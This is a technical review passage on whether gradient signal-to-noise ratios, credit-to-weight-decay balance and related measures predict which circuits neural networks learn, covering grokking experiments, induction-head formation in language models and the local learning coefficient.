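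Making the minibatches four times larger halves the noise. Under Adam, this nearly doubles weight B's speed but raises weight A's by only about 8%. Under SGD, it changes neither speed. Noise can therefore affect which features a network learns first under Adam. The deep linear networks of Corlouer and colleagues are an extreme case, because without label noise every mode has the same signal-to-noise ratio. If each mode had its own weights, Adam would move them all at the same speed, and the weaker modes would finish first because they have less far to go. Under SGD, the stronger modes finish first.

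Adam changes how fast a weight moves, but it rescales the signal and the noise on that weight by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. The formula assumes that the mean and the noise stay roughly constant over the steps Adam averages. *The Hidden Ratio in Adam* (2026) notes that the interpretation is cleanest when Adam's averages of the gradient and the squared gradient cover the same number of steps. With common settings, the average of the squared gradient covers about 100 times as many steps as the average of the gradient.

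This sensitivity to noise also does not explain why Adam works so well on transformers. *Noise Is Not the Main Factor Behind the Gap* (2023) compared optimisers at different minibatch sizes. Sign-based descent came close to Adam when every step used all the training data, which eliminates minibatch noise. With small minibatches, it was sometimes worse than plain SGD.

With the full training set at every step, s is close to zero, and Adam moves almost every weight at nearly full speed, including weights whose gradient comes entirely from sample noise. *On the Optimization and Generalization of Two-Layer Transformers with Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proves that this can harm generalisation. Each input has one part that reveals the answer and another that contains strong random noise. When trained on the full dataset with sign updates, the network quickly fits the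 training examples by memorising the noise, and its loss on new examples stays high. Adam behaved similarly. Adam's built-in ratio thus favours reliable weights over weights with minibatch noise, but does not protect against sample noise.

### Equalising the credit that neurons receive

In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Pascal Sager and colleagues altered the circuit itself by changing the gradient. Their networks had two hidden layers of 256 ReLU neurons and learned addition modulo 31 from 60% of the input pairs. Every step used the whole training set, so there was no minibatch noise.

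The team calls the gradient on a neuron's incoming weights its credit. Some neurons get much more credit than others, and the intervention reduces the difference. If neuron j has gradient gⱼ, and the average length of these gradients in the layer is ḡ, the new gradient is

(gⱼ/|gⱼ|) × ((1 − β)|gⱼ| + βḡ).

Only the length of each gradient changes, not its direction. For two neurons with gradients of length 3 and 1, the average is 2. Setting β = 0.5 gives lengths of 2.5 and 1.5, and β = 1 gives both a length of 2.

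To measure how widely the circuit is spread, Sager and colleagues use the lengths aⱼ of the neurons' outgoing weights. The effective number of neurons is

(sum of aⱼ)²/(sum of aⱼ²).

The effective number of neurons would be 128 if half of the 256 neurons had outgoing weights of equal length and the rest had none. With ordinary training it was about 154, and about 84 neurons were nearly unused. Full equalisation raised it to about 254 and left no neuron nearly unused, while test accuracy fell from 0.998 to 0.976. Both kinds of network used the same Fourier algorithm. Removing one neuron at a time also showed that neurons in the equalised networks affected the output more evenly. In networks that had already grokked, equalisation spread out the outgoing weights within 300 epochs.

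The controls suggest that competition between credit and weight decay, rather than signal strength alone, determines which neurons join the circuit. In these runs, the program adds the weight-decay term to the gradient before Adam rescales the sum. Suppose two neurons each have incoming weights of length 1 and a weight decay of 0.001, which gives a decay term of length 0.001. One neuron has credit of 0.01 and the other 0.0005. Adam gives both neurons steps of similar size, but the step for the neuron with more credit mostly follows the gradient. The other neuron's decay term is twice as large as its gradient, so its step mostly shrinks its weights.

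Sager and colleagues separated the two effects by rescaling the gradient and the decay term independently for each neuron.

| Gradient | Weight decay | Effective neurons | Nearly unused | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 155 | 84 | 0.995 |
| Equalised | Ordinary | 254 | 0 | 0.976 |
| Ordinary | Reduced where credit is low, raised where it is high | 254 | 0 | 0.979 |
| Equalised | Rescaled by the same factor as the gradient | 147 | 92 | 0.996 |

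Changing only the weight decay had the same effect as equalising credit, but equalising credit while keeping each neuron's ratio of credit to decay had almost no effect. This is strong evidence that the ratio of credit to weight decay is what matters here, not the ratio of signal to noise. The weight-decay threshold that Wang and colleagues derived for Fourier frequencies reflects the same kind of balance. Stochastic collapse can't have emptied the unused neurons, because it needs noise that changes from step to step, and this training had none.

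Most of the effect disappeared with AdamW, a variant that applies weight decay separately from the gradient. The effective number was already 91% of the layer without equalisation and rose to 96% with it. The larger effect reappeared in a 30-million-parameter language model trained on minibatches using Adam with the decay added to the gradient. About 24% of the neurons examined ended up nearly unused. Balancing each neuron's decay against its credit cut this to 1.3% and slightly improved the model's loss. On sparse parity, with three relevant bits out of 20 and about 2,000 training examples, equalisation raised the effective number from 15% to 96% of the layer at perfect test accuracy.

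One control does support the idea that unequal credit concentrates a circuit only if it favours the same neurons for a long time. At each step, the team kept the same set of credit sizes but assigned them to neurons at random, so credit was as unequal as before but no neuron kept an advantage. The circuit then spread to about 254 effective neurons.

### Noise that changes and noise that persists

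The same researchers also tested noise directly. They replaced each gradient with a mixture of the true gradient and a random direction perpendicular to it, keeping the total length the same. The random part was about 2.3 times as long as the gradient part. They varied whether the random direction changed over time.

| Random part | Test accuracy | Effective neurons |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.998 | 148 |
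| New direction at every step | 0.993 | 146 |
| Same direction throughout, fading as the training loss falls | 0.984 | 176 |
| Same direction throughout, at full strength | 0 | no generalising circuit |

This is the cleanest test of the idea that a steady push accumulates faster than an erratic one. Noise more than twice as long as the gradient delayed grokking but barely changed the final circuit, as the square-root calculation would suggest. A fixed push of the same size completely prevented generalisation, although the network still fitted its training data. Two of five runs grokked when the fixed push was about 0.6 times as long as the gradient, and four did when it was a third as long as the gradient.

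Sager and colleagues explain the failure through weight decay. Once a network has fitted its training data, weight decay normally removes weight that isn't needed to produce the training outputs, but a constant push can hold that weight in place. This agrees with the circuit-efficiency account of grokking and explains why a push that fades with the training loss does little harm. Like sample noise, the fixed push doesn't average out, but sample noise comes from real examples and its pull weakens as the network fits them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about minibatch noise than about sample noise, and it shows that a circuit can form at nearly the same size with or without minibatch noise.

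Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026), in *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, reached a similar result with networks that learned to combine permutations of five objects. Raising the gradient noise a hundredfold barely changed how long their networks took to grok, but changing the starting direction of the weights did affect it. They used only the symmetry of the task to calculate a target subspace, the equivalent of a set of Fourier frequencies, which makes up 16 of the 120 dimensions available to the embeddings. Networks confined to this subspace from the start grokked after a median of 150 steps instead of 64,050. Moving an ordinary network's embeddings towards it during training also made the network grok sooner, while an equally large move in a random direction had little effect.

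Two subspaces of the same size would work equally well for this task, and the theory doesn't determine which one a network will use. Because there are only two candidates, both known before training, the task would be convenient for testing whether an early signal-to-noise ratio predicts the choice better than the initial weights do.

### Which circuits withstand damage

The networks with equalised credit also show how a circuit's spread affects its robustness. Sager and colleagues removed neurons from the first hidden layer without retraining and, in a separate experiment, trained the networks further on other operations.

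| Test | Concentrated circuit | Spread-out circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy as random deletion rises from 0 to 80% of neurons | 0.67 | 0.77 |
| Neurons removed, most damaging first, before accuracy falls below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Share of neurons removable, smallest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Epochs to learn subtraction (1,410 from scratch) | 640 | 1,540 |
| Epochs to learn multiplication (1,200 from scratch) | 1,800 | 1,940 |

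Spread-out circuits survived random and targeted deletion better because they depended less on any one neuron. Concentrated circuits were easier to prune because many of their neurons did almost nothing. They also learned subtraction about twice as fast, and the nearly unused neurons accounted for about two-thirds of the difference. Removing those neurons before training on subtraction left accuracy on addition unchanged but raised the time to learn subtraction from 652 to 1,204 epochs. Neither kind of circuit helped with multiplication, which doesn't use the frequencies of addition.

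A forecast of robustness therefore has to specify the kind of damage or change. Although both circuits run the same algorithm, the concentrated one is more robust to pruning but not to random deletion.

The signal-to-noise ratio would be a poor predictor of which neurons stay in use. Two neurons in a network trained on minibatches might each have a decay term of 0.001. If the first has credit of 0.0005 and noise of 0.00005, its ratio is 10, and if the second has credit of 0.01 and noise of 0.02, its ratio is 0.5. The decay experiments suggest that the first should shrink, because the decay is twice its credit, and that the second should stay in use. The number of neurons that remain then affects how well the circuit withstands deletion.

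Once training has finished, the outgoing weights are a simpler guide to the circuit. Sager and colleagues forced some networks to have evenly sized outgoing weights without changing any gradients, and these withstood random deletion exactly as well as the networks with equalised credit. The outgoing weights are much less useful early in training. When the networks first fitted their training data, at about epoch 100, nearly all 256 neurons had outgoing weights of similar length. The circuit became concentrated over the next 1,150 to 1,400 epochs, before the networks generalised. A useful forecast would have to use each neuron's credit relative to its weight decay from early in that period. The published comparison between credit and circuit size isn't a forecast, because it uses credit from the last 800 epochs, after the circuit had formed.

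## Evidence from language models

Most of the evidence concerns induction heads, because researchers know how to recognise them but have no list of all the circuits a language model could form. Researchers have followed the formation of these heads in models with up to 7 billion parameters (weights), but the gradient measurements described here come from models with 1 billion or fewer. Current frontier models are far larger and go through more kinds of training, so these results may not hold for them.

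### How averaging builds an induction head

An induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer. In the "Ada Lovelace" example, the previous-token head copies information about "Ada" to the position of "Lovelace", which lets the induction head find that position when "Ada" appears again. Neither head helps much alone, so it is not obvious how small gradient steps could build both.

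Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, studied circuit formation using artificial sequences of characters. Within a sequence, each of a few trigger characters is always followed by the same character, but that character changes from one sequence to the next. For example, "a" might always be followed by "b" in one sequence and by "m" in another, so the network has to find the successor earlier in the same sequence. When the triggers were the same in every sequence, a two-layer transformer got over 99% of these predictions right, compared with about 55% for a one-layer transformer.

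Their explanation starts from the gradient on a matrix that turns an input vector into scores for N possible answers. Suppose the matrix starts at zero and every answer is equally likely. One step with learning rate η then associates answer k with the vector

(η/N)(μₖ − μ̄),

where μₖ is the average input over examples whose answer is k, and μ̄ is the average over all examples. Anything in the input that is unrelated to the answer contributes equally to both averages and cancels. For example, if each input is the sum of a vector for the answer and a vector for a random position, the position cancels and the answer remains. The cancellation is exact only for the population gradient.

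Bietti and colleagues use this result to show that three gradient steps, each on a different matrix, can build an induction head.

The second layer's output matrix, which turns whatever the head attends to into scores for the next character, learns first. At the start, the head attends equally to every character, so the matrix receives their average. The correct answer is always among them because it followed the trigger earlier. Across sequences whose answer is "b", "b" is therefore the only character that appears more often than usual, and the matrix learns to raise the score of "b" when the head attends to "b".

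With 65 equally common characters and sequences of 256 characters, an irrelevant character appears about 3.9 times per sequence, with a standard deviation of about 2. The answer appears about one more time than that, so the signal-to-noise ratio for one pair of characters is about 0.5 in a single sequence, and about 5 after averaging over 100 sequences with the same answer. Even then, the network's predictions are close to random, because it cannot tell which character in the sequence is the answer.

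The next gradient step changes the second layer's attention weights. Attending to the answer now lowers the loss, so the gradient increases attention to whatever distinguishes the answer's position from others. The first layer's output partly distinguishes it. That layer's attention is still even, so its output at each position is a mixture of all the characters up to that point. The mixture contains the trigger only from the trigger's first appearance onwards, and the trigger's share shrinks as more characters follow. Averaged over sequences, the gradient pushes the head to attend to positions whose mixture contains the current character.

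Finally, a gradient step on the first layer's attention weights helps the second-layer head pick out the answer's position. Until then, that head attends to every position after the trigger, because the first layer's mixture at each of them contains the trigger. The loss falls if the mixture at the answer's position consists mainly of the trigger. The trigger can be anywhere in the sequence, but it always comes directly before the answer, so the gradient averaged over sequences trains each position to attend to the one before it, which creates the previous-token head.

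The order matters because the gradients on both sets of attention weights contain the output matrix as a factor. While that matrix is zero, so are these gradients, and averaging cannot reveal a signal. In experiments that froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps, the output matrix could learn its associations correctly on its own, but the attention weights learned nothing until it had done so. As with the staircase functions, a signal-to-noise ratio measured at the start of training would not predict circuits that depend on earlier learning.

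The proof greatly simplifies the problem. It assumes unlimited data, equally common characters and a single trigger per sequence, and the loss includes only the prediction after the trigger's second appearance. Each step changes one matrix, most other weights stay at their random initial values, and a linear approximation replaces part of the attention calculation. One of the proof's error bounds is useful only if the number of possible characters is much larger than the square of the sequence length. The mechanism still worked in experiments with 65 possible characters and sequences of length 256, which are far outside the range that the bound covers.

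When Bietti and colleagues trained all the matrices together, they saw other effects of signal size. The previous-token head learned early positions in the sequence much faster than late ones, probably because triggers usually first appear early and most of the gradient falls there. Rare triggers slowed learning. These runs used minibatches of 512 new sequences, and the researchers did not vary this size to test whether noise also affected the order of learning.

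### Three parts that grow together

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the dependence between parts more directly. They trained two-layer transformers on short sequences of two randomly labeled images and a new query image. The network had to give the label of the image that matched the query. For a long time it guessed between the two labels, and then its accuracy rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

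To find the cause of the delay, the team used a method they call clamping. From the first step of training, they forced some of the network's activity to the values a finished circuit would produce, so that training only had to build the rest. They identified three parts of the circuit: the previous-token layer, matching the query to the right position, and copying the label found there. The sudden change normally lasted about 200,000 training iterations. It lasted about 75,000 when they supplied the previous-token layer. When they also supplied the matching, the plateau disappeared and the network learned to copy smoothly.

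They explain this with a toy model whose output is the product of three parts, a, b and c, that must all be learned. If each part is a single number and the correct product is 1, the loss is ½(1 − abc)², and the gradient on a has size bc(1 − abc). The gradient on each part is therefore small as long as the other two are small. The table gives the results when the parts still to be learned start at 0.1 and any others are fixed at 1.

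| Parts still to learn | Gradient on one part at the start | Time until the product reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.01 | 9.1 |
| Two | 0.10 | 2.3 |
| One | 0.90 | 0.6 |

So no single part has to be complete before the others can start. A similar plateau remained even when the model had perfect attention to the previous token from the start. The proof by Bietti and colleagues has a strict order because its matrices start at exactly zero and change one at a time. With small random weights, all three parts have a weak gradient signal from the beginning, and each strengthens the signal on the others. The plateau can occur without noise, as it does in the idealised parity network.

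The parts also respond to different features of the data. More image classes slowed the matching but not the copying, while more labels did the reverse. A forecast of when an induction head will appear might therefore work better if it treated the parts separately.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether they could predict which heads would become strongest. The network's second layer had eight heads, and they trained the network from the same initial weights with only one of these heads active at a time. Every head could learn the task alone, but some took longer than others. The head that learned fastest alone became the strongest in the full network, but the second strongest had been the third slowest alone. The initial weights seem to have determined which head became strongest, and interactions with that head then seem to have changed how strong the others became. The researchers did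 not measure gradient noise, so we can't tell from this experiment whether a signal-to-noise ratio would have predicted more.

### When induction heads appear in real text

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, found a simple formula for when induction heads emerge. They trained models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on a billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English web text, and also used saved copies of Pythia models with up to 7 billion parameters. To detect induction heads, they gave a model the same random sequence twice and measured how much each head attended from a repeated token to the token that had followed it the first time. They defined the emergence point as the training step at which this score starts to rise.

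If a minibatch contains B sequences of C tokens each, the number of training steps before induction heads emerge is approximately

U = e^13.26 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62).

The constant e^13.26 is about 574,000. Model size did not significantly improve the prediction, so the formula leaves it out.

| Sequences per minibatch | Tokens per sequence | Predicted steps | Predicted training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
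| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 27 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 46 million |
| 64 | 1,024 | 1,700 | 110 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 410 million |

With larger minibatches, induction heads therefore form after fewer steps but more tokens. The predicted and observed numbers of tokens had a correlation of 0.986. This somewhat overstates the accuracy of the predictions, because both numbers are a step count multiplied by the number of tokens per step (B times C), which varied from about 500 to 2 million. Still, in six of the settings, induction heads emerged at similar points across three seeds.

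### Noise averaging or useful examples

A larger minibatch averages out more noise, but it also contains more repeated pairs of tokens from which to learn copying. The formula doesn't show which of these matters, because both explanations predict an exponent of 1 for B. If learning took a fixed number of useful examples, quadrupling the minibatch would cut the number of steps to a quarter. Quadrupling it also cuts the crossover time (σ/μ)² to a quarter. If only the size of the mean gradient mattered, the exponent would be 0.

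The fitted exponent is 0.37, so quadrupling the minibatch divides the number of steps by about 1.7. The optimiser might explain this value. When the gradient is mostly noise, Adam moves a weight at a speed proportional to its signal-to-noise ratio, so at a fixed learning rate the exponent would be 0.5, or lower if some of the important weights had little noise. This explanation is speculative, because Aoyama and colleagues did not measure gradients.

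They suggest that larger minibatches improve each gradient until there is little left to gain, and note that the timing of emergence changed less beyond 128 sequences per minibatch. However, their formula has no such limit and also predicts progressively smaller changes. With 1,024 tokens per sequence, it predicts emergence after about 4,700 steps for minibatches of 4 sequences, 1,300 for 128 and 780 for 512. The levelling off is therefore weak evidence that gradient noise has stopped mattering.

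The effect of sequence length suggests that useful examples matter. Doubling B or C doubles the number of tokens per step, but the exponent for C is much larger. Longer sequences contain more repeated pairs, which strengthens the signal as well as reducing the noise. Aoyama and colleagues tested repetition separately by changing the share of training sequences that contained repeated pairs. More repetition made the induction score rise faster after emergence but did not significantly change the emergence point. Emergence tended to come earlier with more repetition (correlation −0.64), but they tested too few settings to tell whether the trend was real.

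A cleaner test would keep the minibatches the same and add enough fresh random noise to every gradient to match the noise of a smaller minibatch. The number of useful examples would not change. If induction heads then appeared as late as they do with the smaller minibatch, noise would explain the delay.

### Whether induction heads appear at all

In another experiment, Aoyama and colleagues generated text from natural word-pair statistics and controlled how often pairs recurred. Suppose token B follows token A early in a sequence. Frequency is the share of tokens at which such an A appears again, and reliability is the probability that B follows it again. They trained 60 models with different combinations and fitted a boundary,

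reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378),

above which induction heads usually form. At a frequency of 0.5, the boundary is a reliability of about 0.20. At a frequency of 0.05, it is about 0.48.

This experiment suggests that the number of useful examples alone does not predict whether induction heads form. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3 contains as many complete repetitions as text with a frequency of 0.3 and a reliability of 0.1, but induction heads formed only in the first case. In the second, a different token follows A in nine out of ten recurrences, and training on these recurrences discourages copying.

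As a rough calculation, suppose that, without copying, the model gives B a probability of 5% after A. The mean gradient on B's score, averaged over all tokens, is then frequency × (reliability − 0.05). This is 0.025 for the first text and 0.015 for the second, while the noise per token is about 0.16 or 0.17 for both. Signal size and signal-to-noise ratio are therefore both lower for the second text. Both predict the observed difference, so the experiment can't separate them.

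The boundary may also depend on training length, since the models trained for only a billion tokens and a weak but consistent signal could produce an induction head later. More repetition was not always enough. When each token was otherwise independent of the one before it, the main attention measure detected no induction heads even with frequency and reliability both at 0.9, though other measures detected partial copying.

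### Heads that join and leave the circuit

Even an accurate forecast of when a circuit forms may not identify which heads make it up at the end of training. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* examines about ten checkpoints each of Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B, which uses only about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token. All three models had several induction heads within the first 6 to 23 billion tokens of training runs that lasted between 300 billion and 5 trillion tokens.

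For Pythia, whose minibatches contain 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, the formula of Aoyama and colleagues predicts that induction heads emerge after about 0.8 billion tokens. The head that was Pythia's strongest induction head at the end of training attended to the correct position about 4 times as much as to an average position after 1.1 billion tokens, and 172 times as much after 6.3 billion. This timing is compatible with the prediction, but it is not an independent test, because Pythia models were among those used to fit the formula.

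The number of induction heads settled early, but the heads making up the circuit kept changing. Of all the heads that were in the circuit when it first formed or at the end of training, only about a third were in it at both points. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the correct position over 150 times as much as to an average one, but they had almost completely lost this pattern by the end of training. In OLMo, new heads joined the circuit but none left.

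Some of this turnover may be less complete than it looks. Removing groups of heads showed that some former induction heads still helped the circuit, because they had switched to finding earlier copies of the current token. Others no longer contributed to copying and had become attention sinks, heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text contains. No head that became an attention sink later stopped being one. A circuit's function can last longer than the heads that carry it out, so a forecast should state whether it concerns the function or the heads.

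The study also uses the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in a head's output across 2,000 test sequences, as an early indicator. In Pythia's strongest induction head, the ratio rose from 2.6 after 0.13 billion tokens to 27 after 0.54 billion, well before the head acquired its copying pattern. In all ten final induction heads examined, it was high by the time the head formed. But it also rises in heads that specialise in other things, and many attention sinks in these models have higher ratios than the induction heads. A high ratio can therefore be a sign that a head is specialising, but it doesn't show what the head will do.

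The participation ratio comes from a companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), which also reports that removing the induction circuit of three to six heads damages copying in every model tested. The ratio measures activity rather than gradients, so its success is not evidence for the signal-to-noise proposal. A gradient measurement would need to outperform this competing indicator.

### Measuring the ratio by layer

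Gray, Tiwari and colleagues (2024), in *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale*, came closer to measuring the ratio on parts of a language model. They calculated each example's gradient separately in a model with 111 million parameters to estimate each layer's noise scale. The noise scales of different types of layer rose and fell together. The noise scale of the normalization layers, which rescale the activity passing through them and contain few weights, predicted the whole model's noise scale well.

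A similar ratio of gradient noise to signal across layer types is convenient for choosing a minibatch size, and Gray and colleagues used it to shorten training by 18%. But if the ratio is similar in every type of layer, measuring it by layer is little help in forecasting which circuits will form. Individual attention heads could still have different ratios, which a measurement of the whole layer would hide. Gray and colleagues did not compare heads or relate their measurements to particular circuits.

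They also changed the learning rate or the minibatch size halfway through training. A standard theory predicts that the noise scale depends on the ratio of the two. The noise scale changed as predicted when they changed the learning rate, but not when they changed the minibatch size. Comparing noise scales between runs with different settings can therefore be misleading.

Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) released a larger collection of measurements in *OpenGNS*, with noise scales from more than 400 training runs, including language models with 22 million to 1 billion parameters. These values are also only for whole models, not for individual layers, heads or circuits. In one comparison, raising the learning rate by factors of 8 and 16 changed the noise scale by almost a factor of ten. When Aach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each minibatch size, the noise scale followed a similar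 path in different runs. Like McCandlish and colleagues, they found roughly equal noise scales in models of different sizes at equal loss.

The last result might help explain why model size has so little effect on when induction heads appear. If models of different sizes have similar signal-to-noise ratios at the same loss, and reach that loss after a similar number of early steps, the ratio account would predict that their induction heads form at similar times. No one has measured the noise on induction heads in the models Aoyama and colleagues trained, so the connection is only a conjecture.

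### Linking gradients to neurons and predictions

Other researchers have used gradients to find parts of a network with a particular function. In *Training Process Transparency through Gradient Interpretability*, an early experiment, researchers recorded every weight change while training a three-layer language model with 12.2 million parameters. The records took up 882 gigabytes. The researchers first tried to link the changes from each minibatch of 20 examples to the text in it, but the results were too noisy to show any relationship. Recording each example's contribution separately worked better.

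The team kept only the largest changes at each step and looked for words that were unusually common in the examples that caused them. They found a neuron in the last layer associated with the word "war". Setting its weights to zero changed the prediction in 56% of the 232 cases where the model predicted "war" either before or after the weights were zeroed. The neuron had not stood out in an analysis of activity. For another neuron, linked to sport, the same test with the word "season" changed only 14% of predictions, and the method worked poorly in early layers. Large changes from single examples can therefore reveal what a neuron is learning, but this method selects changes by size and does not check whether they keep pointing in the same direction.

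*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (2023) uses the direction of the gradients instead. Its method groups a model's predictions by how similar their gradients are, on the idea that predictions relying on the same circuit should push the weights in similar directions. The researchers applied it to 10,000 predictions by a trained model with 19 million parameters. They chose only predictions with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the correct token a probability of at least 90%.

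They left out predictions that an induction head could make, partly because they had trouble grouping them in early tests. Induction heads are among the best-understood circuits in language models, so this is a reason for caution about identifying circuits by gradient coherence. The difficulty may arise because copying "Lovelace" and copying "seven" use the same attention pattern but change the scores of different words. Measuring the gradients only on the attention weights might reveal more agreement, but this would require knowing which weights to measure.

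*Beyond Patching* (2026) describes a newer method that averages out some of these differences. The method computes a mean gradient for each of several paraphrases of a prompt, finds the directions that these gradients share within each type of layer, and ranks attention heads and other components by their contribution to those directions. This separates the part of the gradient that is consistent across paraphrases from the part that varies with wording, and attributes the consistent part to components small enough to belong to a circuit. However, the method applies to models that have already been trained. Researchers could test whether it predicts circuits by applying it to early checkpoints and checking whether the highest-ranked heads later form the circuit.

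### An early forecast that failed

*From Retrieval Motifs To SGD Circuit Selection* (Alex, 2026), a draft report on ongoing research, is the closest attempt at such a forecast. The model was a three-layer transformer with 626,048 parameters. It read streams of symbols that assigned values to keys and sometimes replaced those values, and it had to recall a key's latest value. Alex identified two groups of features in the model's activity as candidate circuits, here called A and B, and asked which would become useful first.

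The forecast used only information from the first 2,000 training steps. It combined seven factors, including how closely the weight updates aligned with the direction that would strengthen each candidate and how far they had already moved the weights in that direction. The forecast favoured B, but A became useful at step 2,250 and B at step 2,500. A also improved accuracy more on combinations the model had not trained on.

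This result counts only slightly against the proposal. It comes from one run with two candidates, so a random guess would have been wrong half the time. The two candidates also became useful only one checkpoint apart. Alex defined them using later checkpoints, and they shared many neurons, so they may not have been separate circuits. None of the seven factors was a signal-to-noise ratio. The alignment measure is related to consistency, but it doesn't estimate how much the gradient varies between minibatches.

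A second experiment in the same report illustrates a more general problem, that recent gradients indicate how a circuit is changing, which can differ from what it currently relies on. Alex removed eight neurons that recent updates had adjusted in favour of both candidates, which weakened the candidates' activity by 3% to 6%. Removing eight that the updates had adjusted against both candidates weakened it by about 20%. Neither removal reduced the model's overall accuracy in recalling values, so other parts of the network seem to have compensated.

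### The local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient is an alternative to the signal-to-noise ratio that can also be measured on one part of a network. It describes the shape of the loss around the current weights. The nearby weight settings whose loss is within a small tolerance t of the current loss form a region. If halving t divides the region's volume by 2^λ, the coefficient is λ. For one weight w whose loss near the minimum is w², λ is 1/2. For the flatter loss w⁴, λ is 1/4, and for a weight that has no effect on the loss, λ is 0. A lower coefficient means that more changes leave the loss nearly the same, so specifying the weights takes less information.

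Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, measured the local learning coefficient of individual attention heads by varying one head's weights and holding the rest of the network fixed. They did this throughout the training of a two-layer transformer on ordinary text. The heads' curves were similar at first and then diverged. An automatic grouping of the curves matched the heads' functions, which the team had determined separately. Heads that followed a simple rule, such as induction heads, tended to end with lower coefficients than heads that had memorised many common word sequences.

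Two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients when measured on ordinary text, but one had a much higher coefficient when measured on computer code. The researchers predicted that this head specialised in patterns common in code, and removing each head in turn supported the prediction.

The coefficient and the signal-to-noise ratio are most reliable at different times. The standard estimate of the coefficient assumes that the weights are at a local minimum of the loss, where the mean gradient is zero, but this is usually not true while a circuit is still forming. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge this problem and trust the order of the heads' coefficients more than the exact values. They also grouped the heads using curves from the whole of training, so their results show that the groups match the heads' functions, but not that the
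 functions could have been predicted earlier in training.

In 2026, experiments on a toy network produced stronger evidence against using the coefficient alone to detect circuits. The network had to represent several features using only two dimensions. In about a quarter of 20 runs with identical settings, its weights went through a clear transition to using both dimensions fully. The coefficient was higher during these transitions than at randomly chosen times in the same run. But when the features were less sparse and no transition took place, the coefficient drifted about three times as much as in the standard setting. It also did not detect individual features forming around step 700, well before the transition.

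These experiments measured the coefficient of a whole toy network, while the results for language models compare heads within one run. The toy experiments therefore do not refute the finding that heads with different functions have different curves, but they mean that a change in the coefficient is not enough to show that a circuit is forming. A useful control for induction heads would be to train the same model on text with few repeated pairs and check whether the characteristic curve appears even when no induction head forms.
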